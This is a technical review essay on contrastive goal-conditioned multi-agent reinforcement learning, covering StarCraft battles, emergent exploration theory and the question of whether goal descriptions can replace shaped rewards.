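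A high win rate on 3m or 2s3z is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems, because agents that ignore one another can also do well there. The experiment used the original benchmark, whose opponents differ from those in SMAX, so the comparison is only approximate. Even so, the experiment makes ICRL's perfect score on 6h_vs_8z the most informative result in the table.

SMACv2 addresses this problem by drawing new unit types and starting positions for every episode. Nimonkar and colleagues tested teams of five and ten units. ICRL learned faster than both other methods, but its win rates were lower than on the fixed maps. On average, MAPPO ended up with the better policy for teams of five, and ICRL did for teams of ten.

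This is the closest ICRL came to losing in the StarCraft experiments, and it happened on the test that is hardest to pass by memorisation. It is also strange that MAPPO learned in these battles, because researchers generally consider them harder than the fixed maps, and MAPPO never won on most of those. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes agents explore more widely. Another possibility is that some random starting positions are easier, which would give untrained agents a few lucky wins to learn from. IPPO's results are less clear, because Nimonkar and colleagues call its win rate in these battles "effectively zero" in one place and "non-trivial" in another.

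If so, ICRL's advantage is greatest when a reward-based method never gets a first win by chance, and it shrinks once that method has successes to learn from.

### A game of tag

In the pursuit game, three or six predators chase one prey around two landmarks. The prey follows a simple rule. IPPO learned from the game's own reward, which is 10 points for every tag. ICRL's goal was to reduce the distance between the prey and the nearest predator to zero.

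With three predators, ICRL's best average return was 4,705 ± 850, against 3,643 ± 82 for IPPO. Nimonkar and colleagues describe this as matching IPPO, which seems fair because ICRL's results varied ten times as much. With six predators the gap was much wider, at 16,294 ± 2,205 against 5,159 ± 1,760. ICRL also learned faster with both team sizes.

IPPO was trained to maximise these returns. ICRL's goal is met as soon as one predator reaches the prey and doesn't count total tags, but its teams still made more tags than IPPO's.

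Tag is an easier test of learning without feedback than the battles. Predators often come close to the prey by accident, so agents see the goal, or something near it, many times in an episode. In a battle, a team sees the goal at most once, after perhaps 50 to 100 steps. The six-predator game adds evidence that ICRL works well with a larger group.

### One robot, several agents

The main robot task uses Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with two joints per leg. Each leg is an agent that controls its own joints and observes only the nearest other legs. Together, the legs must move the robot's centre of mass to a randomly drawn goal position. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends within half a metre of that position.

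ICRL scored 271 ± 30 and IPPO 7 ± 9. The goals come from a disc of radius 10 metres, so about one in 400 lies within half a metre of the centre, and a robot that started at the centre and never moved would score 2.5 on average. IPPO had learned next to nothing. The ICRL robot spent more than a quarter of its time at the goal, even though it first had to walk there.

In Ant, Nimonkar and colleagues also used ordinary CRL to train a single agent that controlled the whole body, a comparison StarCraft doesn't offer. The team began to succeed sooner than the single controller, after about 1 million steps rather than about 2 million, even though no leg sees everything and the legs have to coordinate their movements without communicating. Later the team levelled off while the single controller kept improving.

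Nimonkar and colleagues explain both halves of this result by the size of the search. A single controller has to find a good combination of movements for eight joints, while each leg only has to find one for two. But the separate legs can't produce every pattern of movement that the single controller can. In principle, a single controller that sees everything can do whatever four separate legs can do, so splitting the robot up can only help by making learning easier. One would therefore expect an early lead that later disappears.

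Parameter sharing may also contribute to the early lead, since each step gives the team four training examples and the single controller only one. Training a separate network for each leg would help tell the two explanations apart.

The advantage also depends on the robot. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the team and the single controller tied. On Humanoid, a more complicated body, the absolute score was so low that the comparison is weak evidence about whether splitting control helps. The safest conclusion is that dividing a body among several agents sometimes speeds up learning and doesn't necessarily make it harder.

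### Division of labour

The units on 2s3z shared one policy but came to behave differently. By 8 million steps, the stalkers stayed back while the zealots moved in close.

To test whether the policy uses unit types, Nimonkar and colleagues first hid each agent's own type from its observations, then hid its teammates' types as well. They did this on 2s3z and the two randomised battles, the only three scenarios in their set with mixed teams. Win rates fell at each step, but hiding only an agent's own type did much less harm than hiding both, which reduced the win rate on 2s3z to 0%.

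Nimonkar and colleagues infer that the mix of types among teammates matters more than an agent's own type. That may be right for the randomised battles, but on 2s3z an agent can work out its own type from the others. If it sees one stalker and three zealots, it must be the second stalker, and if it sees two of each, it must be a zealot. Hiding its type therefore removes very little information as long as the whole team is in view.

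The 0% win rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Nimonkar and colleagues suggest that the network behaved unpredictably when its inputs changed because it had seen only one combination of types during training. If so, the win rate might have collapsed even if the units had never divided up the work. Training new teams without type information from the start would be a better test. If they still won 95% of their battles, specialisation would not be necessary for winning.

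The ablation shows that the trained policy's behaviour depends on unit types, but the evidence for what each type does comes from watching the units.

### Tactics before and after the first win

Nimonkar and colleagues watched teams at several points in training on 2s3z. At first the units ran away from the enemy and died when they reached the edge of the map. They tried several ways of fleeing, including straight back and downwards. Then they began to stand still and attack enemies that approached. All of this happened in the first 2 million steps, before the team had won a battle.

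By 4 million steps, the units were using two tactics that human StarCraft players also use. One is kiting, in which a unit stays just out of an enemy's reach while keeping it occupied. The other is focused fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies. Because a wounded enemy does as much damage as a healthy one, killing enemies one at a time reduces the damage the team takes sooner than spreading shots evenly among them.

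At 8 million steps, the team moved in a more organised way and split into groups that made the enemy easier to eliminate. The units had also begun to specialise by type. By the end of training, they moved in step and all attacked the same target. IPPO's units behaved more or less at random throughout.

The team learned first to flee, and then to stand and attack, before it had ever won a battle. It probably learned kiting and focused fire after its first wins. In the comparison of learning methods on this map, ICRL was already winning 3% of its battles at 3 million steps, so a typical team showing these two tactics a million steps later would already have had some victories to learn from.

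The account also relies on visualisations that Nimonkar and colleagues selected. People readily see plans in moving figures, and a unit that wanders in and out of range can look like it is kiting. A measurement would be more convincing, such as the share of a team's attacks that go to its most-attacked enemy, compared with the share expected if each unit picked its target at random.

The win rates are some indirect evidence of kiting. Osman and colleagues describe 6h_vs_8z as a battle that requires kiting, and ICRL won all of its battles there at its best point. If they are right, the hydralisks must have learned to kite.

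However, the agents learned these tactics against a predictable enemy. The SMAX opponents attack whichever visible unit is nearest, so a unit that steps back at the right moment can draw them along while its teammates shoot. An opponent that was also learning might stop following. The experiments show that a team can discover how to beat a fixed rule, but not whether the same tactics would work against an enemy that adapts.

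## Why agents explore before their first success

Before they had won a battle, the StarCraft teams seemed to change how they fought. A year earlier, Liu and colleagues had seen something similar in a single agent, a simulated robot arm trained on one hard goal, such as getting a block into the left of two bins. The arm learned to reach for the block, then push it, then pick it up, before it had ever put the block in that bin.

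Single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL) works much like ICRL with one agent. It trains two encoders and a policy on relabelled episodes, without rewards. Earlier CRL collected data using a range of human-chosen goals, some easy and some hard, whereas SGCRL gives the agent the same hard goal in every episode.

Liu and colleagues expected this to work badly. Until the agent first reaches the goal, the critic has no example of it, so its scores for that goal should be meaningless. The algorithm also has no mechanism for seeking out new states.

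### Too fast for luck

Liu and colleagues tested SGCRL on three robot-arm tasks and a spiral maze. To measure how hard these were, they first ran a random policy, which never succeeded, even in 75 million steps on each of the robot tasks. SGCRL's figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Random episodes, all failures | SGCRL episodes before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
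| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

After 600,000 failures in a row, a random policy's true success rate is probably below 1 in 200,000. At that rate, it would have at most an 8% chance of inserting the peg within 15,895 episodes. SGCRL's exploration must therefore have had some direction.

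Training on the single goal also led to much higher success rates than training on a range of easy, medium and hard goals, although the easier goals were meant to help. Other algorithms gained little from the single goal. Soft actor-critic rarely reached it, whether it used sparse rewards, hindsight relabelling or even dense rewards. A method that generates subgoals halfway to the goal succeeded only in the spiral maze.

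In all three robot tasks, the arm learned to move around first, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also did things that brought it no closer to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over. Liu and colleagues counted how many different positions the object had been in and found that this number grew more slowly once the agent was succeeding regularly, although no one had programmed a switch from exploring to repeating what worked.

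Runs that differed only in their random seed found different solutions to the bin task. One agent pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. Another usually grasped the block, lifted it and dropped it gently. A third used either method, depending on whether the block started near the wall. All the runs solved the task, but the goal did not determine the method, so an observer could not have reliably predicted how one trained agent would move the block by watching another.

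### What the critic contributes

Liu and colleagues then replaced the two encoders with a single network that took the state, action and goal together. Exploration with a single goal was no longer effective. (They had to cut the batch size from 256 to 32 for both versions because the single network ran out of memory, so the comparison is fair but doesn't use the method's normal settings.)

Another experiment tested whether SGCRL does well because it specialises in one task. SGCRL collects data with one hard goal but trains its policy on many relabelled goals. If specialising explained its performance, training the policy on the hard goal alone should have helped, but it made the results worse.

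The encoders had learned something about the environment before the first success. In the bin task, the goal encoder mapped positions inside the solid wall and floor to longer vectors than positions in the free space around them. Liu and colleagues concluded that the representations probably drive exploration, but said they did not know how.

### Resembling the goal works as a reward

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible answer. The critic in this paper scores an action by the inner product $\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g)$, with every vector scaled to length 1. This product is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The goal similarity of a state $s$, $\psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$, compares the state with the goal in the same way.

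Their first result needs one assumption, which is that training makes the representation of an action equal to the average representation of the states that follow it:

$$\phi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_f)\right]$$

The future state $s_f$ is drawn as in ICRL, with a random delay that makes later states less likely. Under this assumption, the critic's score for an action is the average goal similarity of its future states. Writing out the delay gives

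$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)^\top \psi(g)\right]$$

where the agent starts in $s$ with action $a$. The right-hand side is an ordinary discounted return in which the reward at each step is the goal similarity of the current state. This is Theorem 1: a policy that maximises the critic's score also maximises this implicit reward.

Suppose one action leads to states with a goal similarity of 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half, while another always leads to states with a similarity of 0.4. The policy prefers the first action because its average similarity is higher, at 0.5. The agent can make this comparison before it has ever seen the goal, because every state has some similarity to the goal, even if the value is wrong.

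The assumption usually cannot hold exactly, because $\phi(s,a)$ always has length 1, while an average of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter. Bastankhah and colleagues instead prove that the two sides are approximately proportional if the representations are spread evenly over all directions. This weaker result is enough because proportionality leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

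Theorem 1 explains why the agent heads to a particular place, but not why it leaves. If a corner of a maze kept resembling the goal, the agent would go there and stay.

### Failure lowers the resemblance

An untrained critic represents all states almost identically, so at first they all resemble the goal. Theorem 2 describes what happens next in a region the agent has visited without finding the goal. It assumes that each action and each later state starts with the same share of the goal's representation plus its own random noise:

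$$\phi(s_i,a_i) = c\,\psi(g) + \zeta_i, \qquad \psi(s_f^{(i)}) = c\,\psi(g) + \kappa_i$$

The number $c$ is not zero and is the same for every vector, and $\zeta_i$ and $\kappa_i$ are the noise. The theorem also requires that the goal is not among the states reached, that $\psi(g)$ stays fixed, and that the vectors have many dimensions. Batches must be large and learning steps small. Training then very probably ends with

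$$\psi(g)^\top \phi(s_i,a_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \psi(g)^\top \psi(s_f^{(i)}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

In other words, the visited region loses all its resemblance to the goal.

The reason is that the critic must tell outcomes apart, and a part that all the vectors share doesn't help. When $c = 0.9$, the shared part makes up $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of each vector's squared length, leaving 0.19 for the distinctive part. Even if the distinctive parts separate the outcomes as well as they can, a true pair scores 1 and a wrong pair scores 0.81. In a batch of three, the critic then gives the true outcome a probability of 0.38, barely better than the 0.33 expected from guessing. With $c = 0$, the scores are 1 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.58.

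Each training update to one of these vectors adds a little of its true partner and subtracts a weighted average of all the partners, so the part the partners share cancels out. The distinctive part grows, and scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks the shared part, without training ever pushing the vector directly away from the goal.

Without this last step, the same equations would leave the shared part unchanged. Liu and colleagues did not scale their representations to a fixed length in their original experiments. Their loss included a small penalty on high scores, as ICRL's does, which might have a similar effect, but Theorem 2 doesn't prove this.

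Real exploration also breaks the theorem's assumptions. In a maze with four rooms, the agent visits one room after another, so the vectors don't all start training together. Bastankhah and colleagues found that goal similarity fell anyway. They suggest it also fell because states in a newly entered room still resemble the goal, so the critic can distinguish old rooms from new ones more easily if states in the old rooms become less similar to the goal.

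Once the agent reaches the goal, the process reverses. Training now pulls the representations of the states along the way towards the goal's, because the agent has actually reached the goal from them. Bastankhah and colleagues have not proved that these states end up fully aligned with the goal, but in their experiments a trail of states with representations highly similar to the goal's formed between the start and the goal, and the agent then followed it reliably.

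### Tests without a neural network

Bastankhah and colleagues built a version of SGCRL without a neural network to test whether this behaviour depends on one. It stores a separate vector of 16 numbers for each state and has access to which state each action leads to. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

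The theory predicts that the states the agent has visited most should resemble the goal least before the first success and most afterwards. In the three-disk puzzle, the correlation between visits and goal similarity started high because all states were initially similar to the goal. It then became negative, and turned positive after the agent found the solution. The same pattern appeared with four and five disks.

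They next replaced the vectors with a table that held one number for each pair of states, and trained it with the same contrastive loss. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal and still ended with a low success rate. This makes sense because training changes a table entry only if both of its states appear in the data, so the entries for the goal can't change until the agent reaches it. With vectors, moving one state's representation also changes its similarity to states the agent has never seen, including the goal.

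Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the exploration to low-rank representations, meaning that a few numbers per state have to capture the relations among all the states. The table experiment shows that exploration depends on having vectors, but it doesn't show that they have to be short, since it didn't compare vectors of different lengths. (Theorem 2 actually assumes long ones.)

The choice of data also affects exploration. One maze experiment compared SGCRL, which pursued a single goal, with an agent that pursued a new random goal in each episode. Two small patches of the maze initially had no similarity to the goal. SGCRL avoided them, and the places it visited gradually lost their similarity to the goal. The random-goal agent entered the patches, so its critic also had to distinguish them from the rooms it had visited earlier. This stopped those rooms from losing their similarity to the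 goal, which may explain why pursuing one hard goal worked better than pursuing a range of goals in the robot tasks.

However, an agent doesn't have to collect the data itself. SGCRL learned to solve its task consistently from episodes that a separate SGCRL agent had collected, but only inconsistently from episodes that two classical exploration algorithms had collected.

### Editing what looks like the goal

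Visits could correlate with similarity without being caused by it. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which Bastankhah and colleagues changed the representations directly and observed the agent's behavior. The experiments used the standard algorithm with neural networks in the four-room maze.

In one experiment, a patch of the top-right room was given the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room far more often than in an unmodified run. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch. Theorem 1 predicts this, because each step in the patch earns as much implicit reward as a step at the goal.

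Bastankhah and colleagues also gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's representation, $\psi(s) = -\psi(g)$. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found other routes to the goal. The same happened with a different room. The researchers present this as an early step towards safer exploration, since a designer could mark off a dangerous area without writing a reward. The link between similarity and movement might also help predict where an agent will go.

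A third experiment moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal partway through training. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself.

These results show that goal similarity guides the agent in a simple maze. The evidence for the robot arm is only observational, because Bastankhah and colleagues did not edit the arm's representations to test the theory. In the bin task, the arm moved towards regions with high goal similarity, the similarity of those regions then fell, and the arm went elsewhere, which fits the theory.

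The theory also suggests why different seeds led to different strategies, although neither team tested this. The representations are nearly random before training, so the place that looks most like the goal will differ between runs. Agents in different runs would then start exploring in different places and might discover different techniques.

### Goals that cannot be reached

Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze an impossible goal. The agent seemed to head for the goal and then got stuck, leaving many states unvisited. If failure kept pushing the agent to new places, it should have explored the whole maze.

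Bastankhah and colleagues got a different result in the version without a neural network. They represented the goal with a random vector so that no state in the maze matched it. The agent eventually covered the whole maze. By then every state's similarity to the goal was about zero, so the agent had no basis for choosing one action over another and moved at random from then on.

The difference probably comes from how the two goals were represented. The random vector stayed fixed and didn't correspond to any place. In the earlier experiment, a neural network represented the goal, and networks tend to give similar inputs similar representations. States near an impossible goal may therefore keep representations similar to the goal's, however often the agent fails there. Bastankhah and colleagues say that a fixed $\psi(g)$ is realistic only for states far enough from the goal, so their result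 doesn't guarantee that an ordinary SGCRL agent will keep exploring when its goal is out of reach.

### Directed, but not far-sighted

The process resembles R-MAX, a classical algorithm that assumes every state gives the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise. R-MAX may have to check every state, which is impossible in a continuous space. A neural network can avoid this because ruling out one state also lowers the similarity of its neighbours.

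Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by comparing SGCRL with an agent that earned a bonus for novelty. In the plain four-room maze, SGCRL visited 90% of the cells and the novelty-seeking agent 82%. They then added a reading that changed at random whenever the agent was in one room, which created many new states unrelated to the goal. SGCRL now visited 36% of the enlarged space and the novelty-seeking agent 91%. When they instead added a third dimension that the agent could move through but didn't need, the figures were 40% and 65%. SGCRL therefore did not simply seek out new states.

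This kind of exploration works less well on harder tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained agents to build towers of up to eight cubes. Ordinary CRL did about as well as their new method on a tower of two cubes, but fell behind on taller towers or when the agent had to use a gripper. Two established curiosity-based methods never built the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

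C-Slerp uses contrastive representations to work out intermediate points between the current state and the goal. The policy then pursues the furthest point it seems able to reach. C-Slerp adjusts the number of points to the difficulty of the task. This proved essential on the eight-cube tower, where versions with a fixed number of points, including none, made little progress.

Park and colleagues also repeated the single-goal test in two large mazes, with the goal at the most distant location. C-Slerp had the highest success rates, and CRL was one of only two other methods, out of five, that reached the goal. So the exploration that Liu and colleagues discovered still works in larger mazes. But when a task needs many steps in the right order, resemblance to the final goal may not guide the agent well enough.

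### From one agent to a team

Nimonkar and colleagues use this research to explain ICRL's early learning, but they say only that they "suspect" the same process operates in teams.

Theorem 1 extends fairly naturally to teams. In ICRL, the goal encoder represents outcomes of the whole team. Suppose the representation of an agent's action matches the average representation of the team outcomes that follow it, averaged over the teammates' possible actions as well. If the critic used an inner product, the same steps would then give every agent the same implicit reward, highest for outcomes that resemble victory.

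Theorem 2 is harder to extend to ICRL, whose critic uses the distance between two vectors. Adding the same vector to all of them leaves every distance unchanged, so removing the part they share has no benefit unless the vectors have a fixed length, which the published loss doesn't require. The contrast between old and new outcomes might still lower the similarity of failed outcomes, but no one has proved this for ICRL.

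On the 2s3z map, Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether ordinary exploration techniques could achieve the same result. They added noise to MAPPO's actions or its network's parameters, or gave it a bonus for varied behaviour, and tried a range of settings with five seeds, but it never won. More randomness was evidently not enough, but MAPPO also lacked relabelled goals, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of goal similarity.

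The comparison of critics on the same map is closer to the single-agent ablation. ICRL won far less often when a single network replaced its two encoders, but it still won, so a team can find its first victories without the two encoders.

It is also uncertain how much these teams learned before their first win. The team that Nimonkar and colleagues watched had not won by 2 million steps, but in their separate comparison of learning methods, ICRL teams on the same map won an average of 8% of their battles after 1 million steps, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Some teams may therefore have had wins to learn from very early.

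Part of the early progress may have a simpler explanation. When the goal is a total enemy health of 0, the goal encoder receives a single number, and networks often represent nearby numbers in similar ways. From the start of training, a total of 100 could then resemble 0 more than 400 does, and units would learn to do damage even if failed paths never became less attractive to them. This can't be the full explanation, because ICRL learned the map even better when the goal was a complete observation instead of the health total.

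The later experiments by Osman and colleagues compare win rates, so they don't test the theory directly. Unlike ICRL, their variant keeps no replay buffer of old episodes and updates the policy only for the real goal, never for relabelled ones. It won more often than ICRL in the StarCraft battles, even though updating only for the real goal had hurt SGCRL. Teams can apparently find their first wins without replaying old failures or practising easier goals.

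Repeating the maze experiments with a team would test the theory more directly. Researchers could represent a harmless outcome, such as all units standing in one corner, the same way as victory. The theory predicts that the units would then gather in that corner.

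## Whether describing a goal replaces designing a reward

In goal-conditioned training, designers don't have to decide how many points a kill or a surviving unit is worth, but someone still has to choose the goal. If choosing it takes as much knowledge of the task as shaping a reward, the design work is not reduced, only shifted from the reward to the goal.

### Progress inside a goal

"Total enemy health is 0" describes the same event as "the team has won", but the health total also measures partial progress, which relabelling can use. A designer who chooses it therefore supplies much of the information in a damage reward.

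Suppose the goal mapping instead returned 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Until the first win, every outcome in the buffer would be 0. The critic would have to pick the true outcome from a batch of 256 identical ones, so it would give each a probability of 1/256 whatever its encoders had learned. Because relabelling only helps when outcomes differ, the critic could not learn which actions were better, and the team would make no more progress than one trained with a 0/1 reward.

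Other goals measure progress more explicitly. In tag and in the path-drawing puzzle Connector, the goal is a distance of zero. Osman and colleagues also tested single agents on DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal cell. The goal there is a progress score of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the key's distance to the door with the agent's distance to the goal cell. Whoever designed this score had to know that moving the key towards the door counts as progress, and designing a shaped reward would require the same knowledge.

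Designers can also get a goal wrong. StarCraft units have limited sight, so Osman and colleagues treat unseen enemies as being at full health. If unseen enemies counted as dead, a unit could reach its goal by running away. Nimonkar and colleagues take a similar precaution in tag by setting the distance to a very large number when the prey is out of view.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

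Reward designers have known about such loopholes for decades. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step, and a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can keep gaining points forever by stepping forward and back. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, stepping forward and back loses 2 points in total, the same as without shaping.

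Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode these differences cancel, leaving only a term for the starting state. The best Q-values with and without shaping are related by

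$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best action in every environment.

Suppose the potential in a battle is minus the total enemy health, $\gamma = 1$, and the enemies start with 500 health. Each point of damage then earns 1 point. The potential must also be 0 once the episode is over. A winning team earns 500 points for damage. A team that dies with 320 enemy health left earns 180 points for damage and another 320 when the potential jumps from −320 to 0. Both teams get 500 extra points, so their totals differ only by the reward for winning.

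An ordinary damage reward has no such final correction. If half the return comes from damage and half from winning, a team that wins 40% of its battles and removes 80% of the enemy's health in the others scores 0.64. A team that wins 50% and does no damage in the others scores 0.50, although it wins more often.

The guarantee extends to groups. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that if each player's added reward has this form, the game keeps exactly the same equilibria, even when the players' interests conflict. It does not show which of those equilibria the players will learn.

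A goal such as zero enemy health works similarly. It adds no reward, and only reaching zero counts as success, so the values in between affect how the team learns but not what it is trying to achieve. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that potentials also affect only learning. A learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its initial Q-values. The potential is in effect a first guess about which states are promising, which experience then corrects.

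The similarity ends when the goal differs from the task, as in Connector, where each agent has a separate goal. Ng and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee in that case, because the goal has changed.

### Removing the hand-picked measure

Nimonkar and colleagues tested how much ICRL depends on the health total. On the 2s3z map, they removed the goal mapping, so that an outcome was everything all the agents observed. To make the goal, they took an arbitrary state from an earlier episode and set every enemy's health to 0. ICRL did better than it had with the health total. They suggest that the full observation keeps context that a single number lacks.

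The team still learned to win with the new goal, which included irrelevant details such as the units' positions. This is strong evidence against the idea that ICRL works only because someone chose a convenient measure of progress.

But the designers still had to know which entries recorded enemy health and what value to give them. Those entries also remained in every stored outcome, so the critic could still learn from partial damage. The result shows designers don't have to isolate the measure of progress, at least on this map. A harder test would use observations that omit health.

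Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are difficult to express as a goal. They suggest goals for other games in the same software collection, and for three of these games, including Coin Game, the goal is to "set payoff to $K$", where $K$ is the highest possible payoff or a very large number. Such a goal relies on a payoff that somebody has already designed.

### Contrastive values inside PPO

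Whether goals can replace shaped rewards also depends on how well the resulting agents perform. Osman and colleagues compared the two approaches using contrastive PPO (CPPO) and its team version, ICPPO, which outscored ICRL in the StarCraft battles.

PPO, the algorithm behind IPPO, makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it is better than the policy's average action in the same situation. It normally estimates advantages from rewards. CPPO uses the contrastive critic's scores instead:

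$$A(o,a,g) = f(o,a,g) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid o,g)\, f(o,a',g)$$

Suppose three actions have scores of −1, −2 and −3, and the policy chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average score is −1.7, so the advantages are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. PPO then makes the first action more likely and the other two less likely, while clipping limits the size of the change.

A well-trained critic's scores behave like logarithms of the chance of reaching the goal. An action that doubles this chance, whether from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 60%, therefore scores about 0.69 higher than its alternative. With ordinary values, the differences would be 0.01 and 0.30 before any rescaling. The logarithmic scores may therefore help when success is rare. Osman and colleagues make a related argument that a contrastive critic stays useful when almost every return is close to zero, because it only has to distinguish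 better attempts from worse ones.

### Goals against dense rewards

Osman and colleagues trained PPO and IPPO on each environment's standard rewards, slightly modified in one case. CPPO or ICPPO matched or beat them on 12 of 18 tasks. With the tasks in each environment combined, the contrastive methods matched PPO and IPPO in the StarCraft battles and in Navix, the set of grid worlds that includes DoorKey, and did better in Connector.

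The most striking results are from Connector, where ICPPO's lead over IPPO grew with the number of agents. On the smallest board, with 3 agents, both methods connected every agent in about 91% of episodes. With 10 agents, ICPPO succeeded in 46.2% of episodes and IPPO in 39.3%. With 23 agents, the success rates were 10.7% and 0.6%.

Osman and colleagues give two possible reasons. Larger boards need longer paths, and errors can build up over these paths because IPPO learns partly from its own estimates of later values. Success also becomes rarer, so IPPO has less to learn from.

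The two methods also received different information. ICPPO's goal included each agent's distance to its target, which measured that agent's own progress. IPPO's reward was 1 point when an agent connected and −0.03 for every step before that, regardless of distance. In the reward tests on this puzzle, every agent received the team's total, the default in the software. If the same default applied in the comparison of board sizes, each of the 23 agents had to work out its own contribution from that total. IPPO's collapse on the largest board may therefore partly reflect a less informative reward.

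The Navix comparison has a similar imbalance. PPO received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and penalties of 0.01 for each step and each collision with a wall, and it eventually did equally well without the penalties. This reward is nearly sparse, whereas the DoorKey goal measures progress. The StarCraft comparison is fairer because the dense reward measures damage and the goal measures remaining health. The two approaches performed about equally well there.

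Dense rewards did better in the continuous-control tasks (JaxNav and three single-agent robot tasks). With continuous actions, CPPO can't average over every possible action, so it estimates the average from a random sample. Osman and colleagues suspect that this makes its advantage estimates too noisy, but say they have no strong evidence.

Part of the gap could again come from the two methods receiving different information. JaxNav's reward encourages progress and penalises collisions and near-collisions, while its goal measures only distance. In the two four-legged robot tasks, the reward encourages speed towards the target and a healthy posture, while the goal gives only a position. Giving both methods the same information would show how much of the gap comes from the algorithm.

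CPPO also trailed an older contrastive method on the three single-agent robot tasks, with a normalised score (not a success rate) of 0.806 against 0.916. The older method is built on soft actor-critic, which usually beats PPO at continuous control, so some of CPPO's weakness probably comes from PPO rather than from using goals.

### Seven rewards and seven goals

Osman and colleagues also measured how much the designer's choice of reward or goal matters. They trained IPPO with seven rewards and ICPPO with seven goals, split between Connector with 10 agents and a randomised StarCraft battle with 10 units per team.

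| Task | Rewards for IPPO | Goals for ICPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | 1 for connecting, −0.03 per step before that | Own distance to target is 0 |
| | Minus the distance to the target, at every step | Team's average distance is 0 |
| | 1 for connecting, nothing else | Share of agents connected is 1 |
| | 1 only when all agents are connected | Own coordinates match the target's |
| StarCraft | Damage, plus the result of the battle | Total enemy health is 0 |
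| | A bonus for each kill, plus the result | Each enemy's health is 0 |
| | The result only | Share of visible enemies still alive is 0 |

On both tasks, the gap between the best and worst reward was far larger than the gap between the best and worst goal. Osman and colleagues conclude that mistakes in specifying a goal matter much less than mistakes in designing a reward.

The two lists do not cover the same range, though. Each task's rewards include one given only for the final result, and none of the goals is that coarse. Even the share of agents connected rises from 0 to 1 in ten steps, and the share of enemies alive falls as the team kills them. The rewards closest to these goals are those for each connection and each kill, which are in the middle of the range.

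A yes-or-no goal for the whole team would be the proper counterpart to the sparse rewards, and with relabelling the critic would learn nothing from it before the first success. Including it could have greatly widened the range of goals tested. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that designers have considerable freedom in choosing among goals that register partial progress. For example, replacing distances with a count of connected agents still worked relatively well.

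Single-agent experiments also suggest that how a goal is described can matter little. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a fixed set of recorded episodes to train agents to navigate mazes. In one large maze, a simulated four-legged robot succeeded 30.0% of the time when they described each goal by its exact walking distances from 256 landmarks, and 31.9% of the time when they replaced the distances with random numbers that identified the goal but contained no information about distance.

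Changing how the robot perceived its own position had a much larger effect. With a learned description of the goal and extra features computed from the robot's coordinates, success rose from 32.2% to 83.9%. The agents apparently needed little information about the goal beyond which one it was. But they learned from existing recordings and never had to explore, so the experiment can't show whether a team given so little information could succeed for the first time on its own.

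### An earlier approach that kept the reward

Self-supervised learning can also supplement a reward instead of replacing it. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, trained agents to be predictable to their teammates. Each agent learns a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. It then receives

$$r_i = r_{\text{ex}} + \beta\, r_{\text{in}}$$

where $r_{\text{ex}}$ is the task's own reward, $r_{\text{in}}$ is minus the average prediction error, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. Ideally the predictions would come from the teammates' models. Since an agent has no access to those, it uses its own model and the part of its view that each teammate can also see. Against opponents, the sign changes and agents earn more for being unpredictable.

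The idea is that if one agent is clearly heading for a target, its teammates can go elsewhere. In a task where three agents had to cover three targets, the best version of ELIGN scored 156, compared with 139 for the sparse reward alone. The difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 15. With six agents of different sizes and speeds, curiosity rewards did better than ELIGN, possibly because a mixed group is harder to predict.

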